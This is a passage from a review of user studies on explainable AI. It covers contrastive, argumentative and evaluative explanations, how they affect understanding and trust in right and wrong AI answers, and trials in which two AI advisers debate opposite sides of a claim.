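People clearly scored higher with explanations that used the predicted foil than with one-sided ones, but the gain was modest, about 0.4 more correct answers out of five. While they had the AI's help, people did about equally well with either type of explanation and followed its wrong advice about equally often. The trial measured only short-term learning.

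A mismatched foil seems to lose most of the benefit. Scores were only two points higher with a random exercise as the foil than with the one-sided explanation, though they were eight points higher with a predicted one. But the difference between random and predicted foils was not statistically clear. Buçinca and colleagues note that even a random exercise usually suited the fictional person in some way, so a bad foil could do worse in a field such as medicine.

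Participants' own choices worked no better as foils than predicted ones, though they should have been a perfect match. This may be because people who had already chosen the AI's answer got a one-sided explanation instead of a contrast. Participants who chose first also felt less competent and less free in their decisions than those who saw a contrast before choosing. Asking users for their foil to avoid a mismatch may therefore make the system less pleasant to use.

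People who read contrasts with random exercises felt just as competent and free as those who read contrasts with likely mistakes. In Winikoff's trial too, people who saw only one version of the spatula explanation rated either version about the same for quality. They preferred the full version only when they could compare the two. Users who see a single explanation may not notice that it answers the wrong question, so satisfaction surveys are a poor way to check a system's foils.

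### Trust and responsibility

Contrastive explanations raised trust in some trials, but it isn't clear that the contrast caused this. Le and colleagues found more trust with counterfactuals than with no explanation, while Winikoff found no clear difference between contrastive explanations and none. In the robot-route trial, people trusted the explanation of a move more if it mentioned the shortest route, but mentioning that the move kept future routes flexible had hardly any effect. Both reasons were equally contrastive, so people seem to have cared more about the reason given than about the contrast.

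Winikoff's robot and drone always acted sensibly, so they deserved more trust. But in the diabetes trial, both styles of explanation seemed to persuade people to follow advice even when it was wrong.

An explanation can also help people decide who was responsible for an accident. In *Towards Accountability* (2021), Omeiza, Webb and colleagues tested several types of explanation for self-driving cars on 101 people. The type of explanation mattered mostly in emergencies and collisions. According to Winikoff, people who got contrastive explanations were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss than those who got ordinary "why" explanations, although they understood the car's behaviour no better. This makes sense if accountability depends on what the car could have done instead.

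### Contrast or brevity?

People may like contrastive explanations just because they are short, as Winikoff's texts illustrate. Only the explanations about charging and handing over supplies named a foil, and people did not clearly prefer either. The two explanations that people did clearly prefer each gave a single reason, such as "because I do not have a mixer", and named no foil. A program that picked the most informative reason could have produced the same sentence.

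Brevity doesn't explain all the results, though. People disliked the shortened robot routes and rated their understanding of them lower. In Kulesza and colleagues' experiment with song recommendations, people liked accurate but incomplete explanations least. Van der Waa and colleagues cite a study in which explanations with too many factors made people rely too much on the system, while those with too few made them rely too much on themselves.

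Celar and Byrne came closest to holding length constant, because their counterfactual and causal explanations were each one sentence about the same feature. People still found the counterfactuals, which named the foil (such as "over the limit"), more helpful. So contrast can make an explanation seem more helpful without making it shorter, but in that experiment it didn't help people predict the app's decisions.

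The exercise trial provides some evidence that contrast can also help people learn. Explanations with random and predicted foils had the same layout and covered only the differences between two exercises, so if brevity were all that mattered, the two groups should have learned about equally. But a random exercise may have differed from the AI's choice in more ways, which would have made the explanation longer. The predicted foil also taught people that a popular answer was wrong, which is useful to know in any format.

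None of these trials varied contrast and length independently. Doing so for image J would take four explanations: a short one citing the eight legs, a short contrast adding that beetles have six, a long one listing all five features, and a long contrast comparing those features with a beetle's. If entomologists preferred both short versions, the likely reason would be brevity, and if they preferred both contrasts, it would be contrast. The researchers could then ask the entomologists to predict the label for an animal with six legs and no wings, to see whether the version they preferred had also helped them understand how the system works.

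## User trials of argument-shaped explanations

Users may have liked contrastive explanations because they were short. Argument-shaped explanations are often longer than the alternatives, so people may like them for the extra information. In 2020, Albini and colleagues compared their deep argumentative explanations with LIME and SHAP. This is about the closest anyone has come to testing whether people prefer contrastive and argumentative explanations to functional ones. The strength of this evidence depends on how they built the explanations.

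### From a neural network to an argument graph

The network in the trial sorts news articles into four topics. It reads up to 150 words and passes them through 20 filters, each of which responds to certain phrases of two to four words. The filters then determine the topic.

Albini and colleagues first choose which parts of the network to treat as arguments, in this case the words, the filters and the winning topic. A word that affects several filters becomes several arguments, one for each filter. Like Dung, they count anything as an argument if it attacks or supports something else, so a filter qualifies even though nobody has offered it as a reason.

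Next they label each influence as attack or support. For the news network they used layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that works backwards from the output and divides the credit for it among the neurons that contributed. A filter with a positive share supports the topic, and a filter with a negative share attacks it. The size of the share is the argument's strength, written $\sigma$. They wanted strengths that add up, so that for any argument $a$ with supporters or attackers

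$$\sigma(a) = \sum_{b \text{ supports } a} \sigma(b) \; - \sum_{b \text{ attacks } a} \sigma(b)$$

Suppose two filters support "business" with strengths of 1.5 and 0.9, and a third attacks it with a strength of 0.4. The topic then has a strength of 2.0. SHAP scores add up in much the same way, so this graph is close to a two-stage feature attribution, from words to filters and from filters to the topic.

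The last step is to decide what to show. Most people can't interpret a filter, so the explanation shows each one as a word cloud of the phrases that activate it most. Green arrows mark support and red ones mark attack. Users see only the strongest filters, and can click a word cloud to see which words in the article supported or attacked that filter.

The same steps can produce very different explanations. One graph for an image classifier had nearly 1.5 million arguments, but users would see only eight filters and a heat map of the picture. Albini and colleagues left attacks out of that version, so it includes no reasons against the label.

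### What the 72 participants did

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and few knew anything about machine learning. They first did five tasks that tested whether people could read the explanations:

| Task | Answers that fitted the network | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Match a filter's word cloud to a topic | over 97% | – |
| Pick which of four phrases fits a word cloud | 65.5% | 25% |
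| Name the topic from the strongest supporter and attacker, without the article | over 80% | 25% |
| Match a phrase from an article to a topic | over 96% | – |
| Pick which of two words fits a word cloud | 85% | 50% |

People could clearly make sense of the word clouds, but the results don't show that arguments gave them a better understanding of the network. It isn't hard to guess that a cloud of financial phrases belongs to business news, and nobody did these tasks with LIME or SHAP explanations for comparison.

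For the comparison, each participant saw an article, the topic the network had chosen and three explanations. One was a graph of the probability of each topic, one was the argument-shaped explanation, and one came from either LIME or SHAP. Participants answered "no", "somewhat" or "yes" to whether each explanation was easy to understand, gave insight into the network and inspired trust.

Participants rated the argument-shaped explanations as more insightful than those from LIME (p < 0.004) and SHAP (p < 0.006). They also rated them as more trustworthy than SHAP's (p < 0.002), but not clearly more trustworthy than LIME's (p = 0.32). Albini and colleagues also say the explanations are easier to understand, but when discussing the results they give significance tests only for insight and trust.

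They used a statistical test meant for separate groups of raters, but the same people rated all three explanations. This mismatch usually makes real differences harder to detect, so it probably didn't produce the positive results, though it may have hidden a difference in trust from LIME. The three clear differences would also remain significant after a standard correction for six comparisons, which requires p-values below about 0.008.

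### What the trial compared

So people did rate these explanations higher in some respects. It is much less clear that they did so because the explanations were arguments.

Albini and colleagues chose LIME and SHAP for their "argumentative spirit", so the trial compared one kind of argument with another. The graph of probabilities was the only explanation that wasn't an argument, and it gave no reasons. If people preferred arguments to the graph, that might only mean they like to be given reasons.

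The explanations also differed in depth, so people were bound to find the argument-shaped ones more insightful about the network's inner workings. Albini and colleagues write that they expected this result.

The argument-shaped explanations also looked different, with word clouds, coloured arrows and parts to click on, whereas LIME and SHAP appeared in the standard formats of their software. This may be why participants trusted the argument-shaped explanations clearly more than SHAP's but not clearly more than LIME's. LIME and SHAP both give flat lists of words for and against a topic, so differences in depth or argument cannot explain why people would trust one list more than the other. Albini and colleagues suggest instead that participants lacked the expertise to appreciate the advantage over LIME. The difference between the two results could also be due to chance.

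Finally, the trial used only articles for which the network was more than 95% confident. Albini and colleagues had a good reason, because when an explanation of a doubtful prediction seems implausible, the network may be at fault rather than the explanation. But reasons against a conclusion are most useful when the conclusion is doubtful. In the arthropod example, this would be like testing explanations only on the clearest photographs, which wouldn't show whether they help the entomologist catch the ten wrong labels, or whether the extra trust extends to those labels.

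### Physicians and three kinds of argument

Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, asked eight physicians to rate explanations of ten real cases in which a patient had briefly lost consciousness. The possible diagnoses were epilepsy, syncope (fainting) and psychogenic seizures, which have psychological causes. The researchers turned the output of LIME and a counterfactual method into sentences using three templates. For a patient with syncope, the explanations were roughly these:

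| Template | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Attribution | The episodes happen only when the patient is upright, and lying down helps, so this is very likely syncope. |
| Counterfactual | If there were clear triggers and the episodes varied a lot, it would probably be a psychogenic seizure. If the brain recording showed signs of epilepsy and the episodes also began in other positions, it would probably be epilepsy. |
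| Exclusion | There are no clear triggers and no signs of epilepsy in the brain recording, so it probably isn't epilepsy. There is no psychiatric history and no uncoordinated movement, so it probably isn't a psychogenic seizure. |

The physicians found the attribution arguments the most comprehensible and most plausible. Liedeker and colleagues call the difference significant, but they report no statistical test, and only eight people took part.

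The result is surprising because the physicians often argued by exclusion themselves. Before seeing the explanations for each case, they wrote their own. Most often they said that the case was typical of the diagnosis. Their second most common approach was to rule out the alternatives, and their third was to list symptoms, which is closest to the attribution template. They also combined these approaches. People therefore don't necessarily rate the kind of explanation they use themselves highly when a machine provides it. This is a problem for anyone who infers which explanations people want from the ones they give.

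However, the physicians may have been reacting to something other than the type of argument. The attribution template uses two features, while the others use two for each rejected diagnosis, so they are about twice as long. The researchers also edited the attribution arguments. If LIME picked a feature that medical experts didn't consider relevant to the diagnosis, they replaced it with one the experts did. This would make the attribution arguments more plausible but less faithful to the model. The researchers describe no such step for the other templates.

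Some of the other arguments may have seemed wrong to the physicians. In the syncope case, the counterfactual and exclusion arguments both depend on the premise that the episodes had no clear triggers, but one physician listed triggers among the reasons for diagnosing syncope. Someone who disagrees with a premise will probably find the argument implausible whatever its form.

The physicians gave mostly low ratings for every template when asked whether they would use a similar explanation with a colleague. In interviews, they said they had no information about how reliable the predictions and explanations were. They also disliked getting the same types of argument for every case, and thought explanations should depend on how difficult the case was.

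The doctors may not have needed an argument, because in eight of the ten cases all of them had already reached the correct diagnosis, and they were generally confident. In Bex and Walton's terms, a speaker has no reason to argue for something the listener already accepts. Doctors who disagreed with the system might have valued the arguments more.

Liedeker and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which Grando and colleagues used formal argumentation to explain why patients had responded unexpectedly to treatment. Clinicians compared the new explanations with those of an earlier version that explained less. They preferred fewer explanations in some situations, and sometimes preferred text to graphics.

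### Recommendations with reasons against

Shoppers often do have to decide whether to accept a conclusion, because a website recommends something that they haven't yet chosen. Naveed, Donkers and Ziegler (2018), in *Argumentation-Based Explanations in Recommender Systems*, had 60 students choose cameras from a list of five recommendations. One group of 20 read only that other users had rated the cameras highly. Another read that the cameras had features they liked and that people with similar tastes approved. The third group read reasons for and against each camera. The mean ratings, from 1 to 5, were:

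| What students rated | Popularity | Reasons for | Reasons for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 2.87 | 3.75 | 4.35 |
| Whether there was enough information | 3.50 | 3.85 | 4.20 |
| Overall satisfaction | 3.30 | 3.60 | 4.15 |
| Intention to use the system | 2.55 | 3.13 | 3.56 |
| Confidence and trust | 3.48 | 3.50 | 3.80 |
| Ease of use | 3.90 | 4.45 | 4.15 |

Explanations that gave reasons for and against did clearly better than explanations based on popularity in the first four rows of the table, but not in trust or ease of use. The comparison with students who read only reasons in favor is more useful, and the main analysis found no clear advantage over that group.

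Even a clear advantage would have been hard to attribute to the argumentative structure, because that version also drew on photographers' reviews and on advice about styles of photography. It told some users that a camera was "perfect for your sport photography needs". Naveed and colleagues suggest this may explain why more users wanted to use the system, but a one-sided explanation could have included the same reason for buying the camera.

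They also concluded that only students with an intuitive thinking style benefited from the arguments. But this analysis sorted the 60 students into 35 groups by their exact scores for intuitive thinking, so most groups had only one or two people.

Naveed and colleagues based their explanations on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, which distinguishes the roles of a claim, its evidence and possible objections. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which people and a language model edit such arguments together. The four professionals who tried it pointed out that knowing the role of a piece of evidence isn't enough to judge its quality, which depends on things like its source and how recent it is.

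Rago, Cocarascu and colleagues (2020), in *Argumentation as a Framework for Interactive Explanations for Recommendations*, tested whether the format of an argument matters. Their system predicted which films people would like and explained itself when someone disagreed with a prediction. It used one argument graph to produce three formats:

- A table listed up to three things that counted most for or against the film, such as an actor or a genre, with the rating that the system thought the user would give each.
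- A short text followed one chain of reasons. For example, the system inferred that someone would like *Breakfast at Tiffany's* because of Audrey Hepburn, and that they liked her because they had liked *My Fair Lady*.
- A conversation gave the same chain one step at a time, as the user asked for more.

All three formats let users correct the system, for instance by changing their rating of an actor.

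Fifty-one people chose which of nine descriptions matched how the system worked, once before and once after seeing their first explanation. Significantly more of them chose the right one afterwards, whichever format they had seen, but they didn't feel they understood the system any better. Their trust also rose, again with no clear difference between formats.

The table resembles a feature attribution, so this result might suggest that people learn as much from a list as from a chain of reasons, but only ten people saw the conversation first, too few to detect a modest difference. Rago and colleagues also point out that people who are paid to finish quickly may favour the two faster formats. Hernandez-Bocanegra found in doctoral research on recommender systems that letting users ask questions and receive answers can improve their ratings of explanations, including for transparency and trust.

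Every explanation in Rago and colleagues' trial came from an argument graph, so the trial can't show whether an ordinary description of the system would have worked as well. People may respond to almost any explanation. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), trust rose significantly once people had an explanation, but whether the explanation was visual, a set of rules or ordinary language made no clear difference.

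### The same argument as a graph or as text

Most of these trials changed the information and the layout together. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) changed only the layout. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, wrote an argument for an answer to each puzzle in a set. Some of the 204 participants saw the argument as an interactive graph, with different colours for support and objection. Others read the same content as text with headings and bullet points.

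About half of the participants did verbal puzzles, such as working out when someone could have gone to the park. The rest did visual puzzles about patterns of shapes. Everyone answered 15 questions. After each one, they saw an argument and could then change their answer. Five of the arguments supported wrong answers.

| Graph compared with text | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI answers that people corrected | 13 percentage points more | 23 percentage points fewer |
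| Satisfaction | 0.76 points lower | 0.74 points higher |
| Mental effort reported | 0.53 points higher | 0.94 points higher |

For each type of puzzle, people were more satisfied with the layout that helped them less. In the verbal puzzles, the graph made the AI's mistakes easier to see, and some participants said they lost confidence in the AI as a result. The graph helped only on hard verbal questions, and mostly helped people who enjoy thinking hard. In the visual puzzles, people spent less time on each question with the graph (28 seconds against 37) and seemed to overestimate how much they had understood.

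This result suggests that argument graphs may be a poor way to explain how a system labels pictures. The graph described shapes in abstract statements that people had to match back to the picture, and many asked for highlighting in the picture itself. A circle around a spider's five visible eyes might likewise help an entomologist more than an argument graph about them, even if she liked the graph more. But a photograph of a spider is much easier to describe in words than these patterns were, so the problem might be smaller.

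Layout may also have affected the results of the news trial. Wang and colleagues cite a study of recommender systems in which people found explanations drawn as graphs more usable and intuitive than feature scores, although text sometimes helped them understand better. If people generally like graphs, Albini and colleagues' explanations might have had an advantage over LIME and SHAP whether or not they were arguments.

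### What a fair comparison would hold constant

None of these trials compared an argument with the same information presented in another way. Wang and colleagues came closest, but both of their groups read arguments. The missing control is an explanation that gives the same facts, at about the same length and in the same layout, without saying how they bear on the conclusion.

For image J, this would mean writing at least three versions of the explanation. They would differ only in how they present the facts, as in these lines about the eyes:

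| Version | What it says about the eyes |
|---|---|
| Facts only | Five eyes are visible. The other three may face away from the camera. |
| Reasons for and against | Against "spider": five eyes are visible. For "spider": the other three may face away from the camera. |
| Full argument | Against "spider": five eyes are visible. Reply: the other three may face away from the camera, so this is only a weak reason against. |

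LIME and SHAP already mark which features count for and against an output, so comparing them with a full argument tests only what the replies add. To find out whether people want reasons for and against at all, researchers would have to include the version with facts only. If they gave the reply about the hidden eyes only to readers of the full argument, as a real system might, they couldn't tell whether any benefit came from the argument or from the extra fact.

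Depth needs a separate test, in which researchers could show people the same word clouds with and without the attack and support arrows, and compare both with flat explanations that leave out the filters. If people rated the two word-cloud versions equally, and both above the flat explanations, they would be responding to depth.

Testing more than one format would also be wise. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) reports two healthcare studies in which people trusted explanations from one method more than those from a rival. But when the researchers looked at each format separately, the advantage was clear for one format in the first study and for a different one in the second. Testing a single format could have led to a misleading conclusion in either study.

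The cases should include some that the system gets wrong, and the researchers should record what people decide as well as which explanations they like, since people can prefer explanations that lead them to worse decisions. If only ten labels in 100 are wrong, each entomologist would have to check many images to reveal a difference in the number of errors caught. A third of Wang and colleagues' arguments were for wrong answers, which makes the test more sensitive, but people may be more suspicious of a system that is wrong so often than of one they would use in practice.

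## Persuasive explanations, misplaced trust and evidence for both sides

Even if a fair comparison found that people prefer argumentative explanations, those explanations might not help them understand a system any better. If an explanation they like also makes them trust the system more, they may accept its wrong answers along with its right ones.

### Feeling that you understand

Psychologists knew long before explainable AI that people overrate their own understanding. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work, and afterwards they rated their understanding lower.

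People also overrate explanations that sound scientific. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg and colleagues gave 81 people with no training in neuroscience good and bad explanations of psychological findings. The bad ones mostly restated the finding. Some versions also mentioned brain scans, which added nothing to the reasoning. The average satisfaction ratings, from −3 to +3, were:

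| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With irrelevant neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Bad | −0.73 | 0.16 |

The brain scans made almost no difference to good explanations but made bad ones seem acceptable.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, found a similar gap between felt and real understanding with explanations of a simulated AI. Their 200 participants looked at wavy lines and predicted whether the AI would put each one in class A or class B. The answer depended on whether one part of the line held a peak or a valley, which was hard to spot among other peaks and valleys. A heat map highlighted the part that the AI had supposedly used, but for some groups it was partly in the wrong place:

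| Share of the highlight in the right place | Correct predictions | Agreed that they understood how the AI works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | – |
| 70% | 54% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

In the bottom two groups, people's prediction accuracy was barely above the 50% that guessing would give, yet about four in ten said they understood the AI. Across all groups, people's ratings of the explanations were only weakly related to their prediction accuracy.

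A correct explanation wasn't enough either. With a perfect heat map, some people predicted very well while others stayed close to chance. Of the 23 who got at least 80% right, only 12 could say what the AI was looking for. The heat map showed where to look, but people had to work out the rule themselves. Every group had a heat map, so the trial doesn't show whether a misplaced one is worse than none.

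The two healthcare studies in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* also measured both kinds of understanding. Members of the public rated how well they understood explanations of a cancer risk score. On average, they gave SHAP charts 5.62 out of 10 and a text version of a simpler method 6.55. The simpler method reports how the risk would change if one feature were normal. When participants then had to pick which of four descriptions fitted the percentages they had just seen, they did no better than guessing with either method.

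Language models can now write a plain explanation to go with any chart. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts from methods such as LIME and SHAP, both alone and with text by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the model's prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. But participants didn't have to predict or correct anything, so they may only have felt that they understood more.

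Truss and colleagues found that trust rose most among people whose sense of understanding rose most, and suggest that the greater sense of understanding led to the greater trust. The texts also gave people a more direct reason for trust. The language model that wrote them was told to include any relevant accuracy improvements, and its text about a circuit board included a report that such heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Readers could trust the system because of that figure, even if they didn't follow the chart at all.

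These results fit the wider pattern in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022). This review of 97 user studies found that explanations improved people's sense of understanding but had mixed effects on tested understanding and on trust.

### Trusting right and wrong answers

In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people a language model's answers with explanations of different lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident that an answer was right, even though the answers were no more accurate. This is a particular risk for argumentative explanations, which need extra length to cover objections and replies.

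An increase in trust can also be justified. In the trial described in *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, 213 people adjusted the settings of a simulated egg cooker, starting from an AI's recommendation. They cooked 29% of the eggs perfectly without an explanation and 54% with one, and their average trust score rose from 58.6 to 61.2. The explanations told people which settings to change, so people had good reason to value them. However, everyone cooked the eggs without explanations first, so practice may account for some of the improvement, and familiarity for some of the increase in trust. Winikoff's trial with the robot and the drone showed that explanations don't always raise trust.

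An explanation can steer people away from a bad answer if it discloses the answer's weaknesses. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, studied answers from language models that look up documents before they write. Participants compared pairs of answers, one drawing on relevant documents and the other on poor ones or none. They trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations, and in 165 with explanations such as a list of supporting passages or a warning that an answer had "no traceable origin".

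In the other 135 comparisons, people didn't prefer the better answer despite the explanations. Some comments show that this was because people liked answers that were clearer, more detailed or easier to act on, or because they saw no need for sources on matters of opinion. The exact figures aren't very reliable, though, because only 21 people took part and six of them made 180 of the 300 comparisons.

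Most explanations of AI decisions defend the answer instead of warning that it may be wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), an early and influential test of their effect, Bansal and colleagues had people judge reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. The entomologist would therefore accept more of the 90 right labels, but also more of the ten wrong ones.

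### Miller's alternative to defending one answer

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, blames such results partly on the recommendation. People tend to fixate on the answer a system gives and don't think enough about the alternatives. Miller imagines two friends who both have excellent judgement. Bluster tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it, but never recommends an answer. Miller thinks most explainable AI resembles Bluster and proposes "evaluative AI", modelled on Prudence.

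Suppose the entomologist thinks image J shows a beetle. A system like Bluster would reply that it is a spider, because it has eight legs and beetles have six. An evaluative system would tell her that the missing stinger fits a beetle, but that the eight legs, missing wings and missing compound eyes count against one. If she then asked about a spider, it would list the evidence for that and note that the five visible eyes count against it. The difference would matter most for the ten images that the system gets wrong, because a system like Bluster would argue for the wrong label, while an evaluative one could also show her the evidence for the right one.

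Miller's main argument is that this is closer to how good decision-makers think. Research by Gary Klein and colleagues suggests that experts use intuition to narrow down the options and then look for evidence on each. Miller also cites Jenny Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. Trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. A system that only defends its recommendation gives them little help in finding that evidence.

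Miller also points out that a doctor who uses an AI system must judge both what is wrong with the patient and whether the system's reasoning is sound. Explaining a recommendation helps mainly with the second judgment. This resembles the difference between explaining why the system labelled image J a spider and arguing that the animal is a spider.

The proposal departs from Miller's survey, in which he took the machine's decision as given and considered how best to explain it. He recommended contrastive explanations there and even saw a use for convincing but less likely ones. In 2023, he called contrastive explanation "persuasive" because it gives reasons for the recommended answer and against the others. A user who asks "why not a beetle?" learns what counts against that answer but not what supports it.

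Miller still thinks the survey's findings apply to how a system presents evidence, and an evaluative system could contrast any two options the user wants to compare. Miller also accepts that recommendations may remain the best approach for some purposes, such as making large numbers of decisions. Evaluative AI is for important and infrequent decisions, where a person is accountable and has time to think.

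When Miller asked an audience which of the two imaginary friends they would prefer, only three out of more than 100 chose Bluster, but the effort of using Prudence's method may change people's minds. Miller cites 2021 experiments in which Buçinca and colleagues made people engage with a problem before seeing the AI's recommendation, for example by having them decide first. This slightly reduced over-reliance, but people liked these versions least. Miller expects evaluative AI to demand more mental effort too, and concedes that people who ignore explanations might also ignore evidence.

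*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, acknowledges the same drawback but argues that the effort can be worthwhile in fields such as medicine and law. Some tools already exist, including one in *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) that shows the evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses.

### Trials of evaluative AI

The first controlled trial came from Miller's own group. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, generated the evidence with a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis $h$ and a feature $x$, the weight is

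$$w = \ln P(x \mid h) - \ln P(x \mid \text{not } h)$$

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose 90% of spider photographs show eight legs, compared with 1% of other photographs. Eight legs then have a weight of ln 0.9 − ln 0.01, or 4.5, in favour of "spider". If 10% of spider photographs and 40% of the others show exactly five eyes, that feature has a weight of ln 0.1 − ln 0.4, or −1.4. If the features are independent, their weights add up to 3.1 in favour of "spider".

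Le and colleagues describe these weights as similar to LIME and SHAP scores. For the user, the main difference is that an evaluative system shows a set of scores for each option, not just for the recommended one. Evidence for both sides can therefore consist entirely of input-output explanations.

In the trial, 302 people estimated whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence but not the prediction, and a third saw evidence for all three prices but no prediction. The AI was wrong about half of the houses.

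| Result | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence for every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Time taken | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

People who saw evidence for every price made the best estimates, though the improvement was small, and they took no longer. They followed far fewer wrong predictions than people who saw recommendations, but also disagreed with more correct ones.

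Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose people treated the arthropod system's labels the same way. With recommendations, the entomologist would accept about 74 of the 90 right labels and reject about three of the ten wrong ones. With evidence for every option, she would accept 68 right labels, six fewer, and reject about five wrong ones, two more. On these figures, recommendations lead to more appropriate reliance overall when the AI is right more than about 76% of the time. People might behave differently with a more accurate system, and catching two more errors may be worth losing six right labels if the errors are dangerous. But a trial in which the AI is wrong half the time favours any design that makes people agree with the AI less.

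Showing evidence for every option doesn't help if the evidence is misleading. In a second experiment by Le and colleagues, 95 other people explained their choices. For one expensive house, all the evidence supported a medium price, and everyone who saw the evidence for every price chose medium.

In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) predicted that people using evaluative AI would make the best decisions, but it did not clearly improve them. Participants estimated how likely it was that each of four people earned more than the median income. Depending on their group, they worked alone or saw a recommendation, the evidence for and against, or both. In the group meant to represent evaluative AI, people saw evidence only if they clicked a button for it. Participants engaged with the evidence only superficially, despite a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy.

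This version was closer to Miller's proposal in one respect, because people chose what evidence to see and when. In the house price trial, some evidence was on the screen from the start, which Kornowicz suggests may have influenced people's decisions. The tasks also differed, so it isn't certain why one trial found a benefit and the other didn't. But Kornowicz's result fits Miller's fear that people might ignore evidence as they ignore explanations. The system sorted SHAP scores into reasons for and against, and that layout alone didn't make people think harder.

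In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) looked for effects that accuracy doesn't show. They asked 290 people whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, provided the AI help, which was right 70% of the time. Accuracy didn't clearly differ between groups, but people who explored evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who only got a recommendation.

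The groups did differ in how much evidence they needed before saying that a theme was present. Benk and Miller measured this threshold as

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

where $H$ is the share of real themes that a person finds and $F$ is the share of false themes that they accept. $Z$ converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A higher $c$ means that the person demands more evidence, and 0 is neutral. People without AI help had a strict threshold of about 1.16. The other groups differed from them as follows:

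| Help from the AI | Difference in threshold |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with alternatives to explore | −0.21 |
| Evidence without a recommendation | −0.09 (not statistically clear) |

Adding an explanation to the recommendation lowered the threshold the most, which supports Miller's view that such explanations persuade. For example, if someone moderately good at telling real themes from false ones lowered their threshold from 1.16 to 0.82, they would find about 50% of the real themes instead of 37%, but accept 5% of the false ones instead of 2%.

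A lower threshold isn't always worse, although Benk and Miller call this change a "hidden bias". People in this task were so cautious at first that they probably missed many real themes. The change would be worrying in a criminal investigation, where a false match could lead to a false accusation, but it might be welcome in a first screening for disease. The evidence for evaluative AI is also weaker than it looks, because its difference of −0.09 is only 0.10 from the difference for plain recommendations, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.06.

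Knowing more about the task made people better at telling real themes from false ones but didn't change their thresholds. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices. But the participants were laypeople with varying knowledge of word puzzles, so doctors or forensic analysts might react differently.

### Two AI advisers on opposite sides

Researchers have also tried giving each side its own AI adviser, instead of having one system present both. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Some consulted a single AI adviser, and others heard two advisers argue for opposite verdicts. People were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with two advisers. Those with mainstream beliefs gained the most, but the debates also moved some sceptics towards the accurate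 answer.

Other trials used questions about stories that the debaters had read and could quote from, but the judges hadn't read. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues found that human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate between language models, compared with 60% without arguments. This shows that arguments helped, but it doesn't show that judges needed to hear two sides.

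*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Michael and colleagues, compared hearing two sides with hearing one, mostly with human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser. The comparison with weaker AI debaters suggested that skill makes debates more useful but one-sided advice more harmful, presumably because nobody challenges a persuasive adviser who is wrong.

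The single adviser in that trial argued for the wrong answer half the time. As with the house prices, this makes one-sided advice look worse than it would from a system that is usually right. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, a fact-checking study with 80 people, Si and colleagues (2023) found that one-sided explanations let people check claims faster than a search engine did, with similar overall accuracy, but that people relied on them too much when the explanations were wrong. Explaining why a claim might be true and why it might be false reduced this overreliance. But people then did worse on the claims where the one-sided explanation had been right, and overall they were no more accurate than people who used the search engine.
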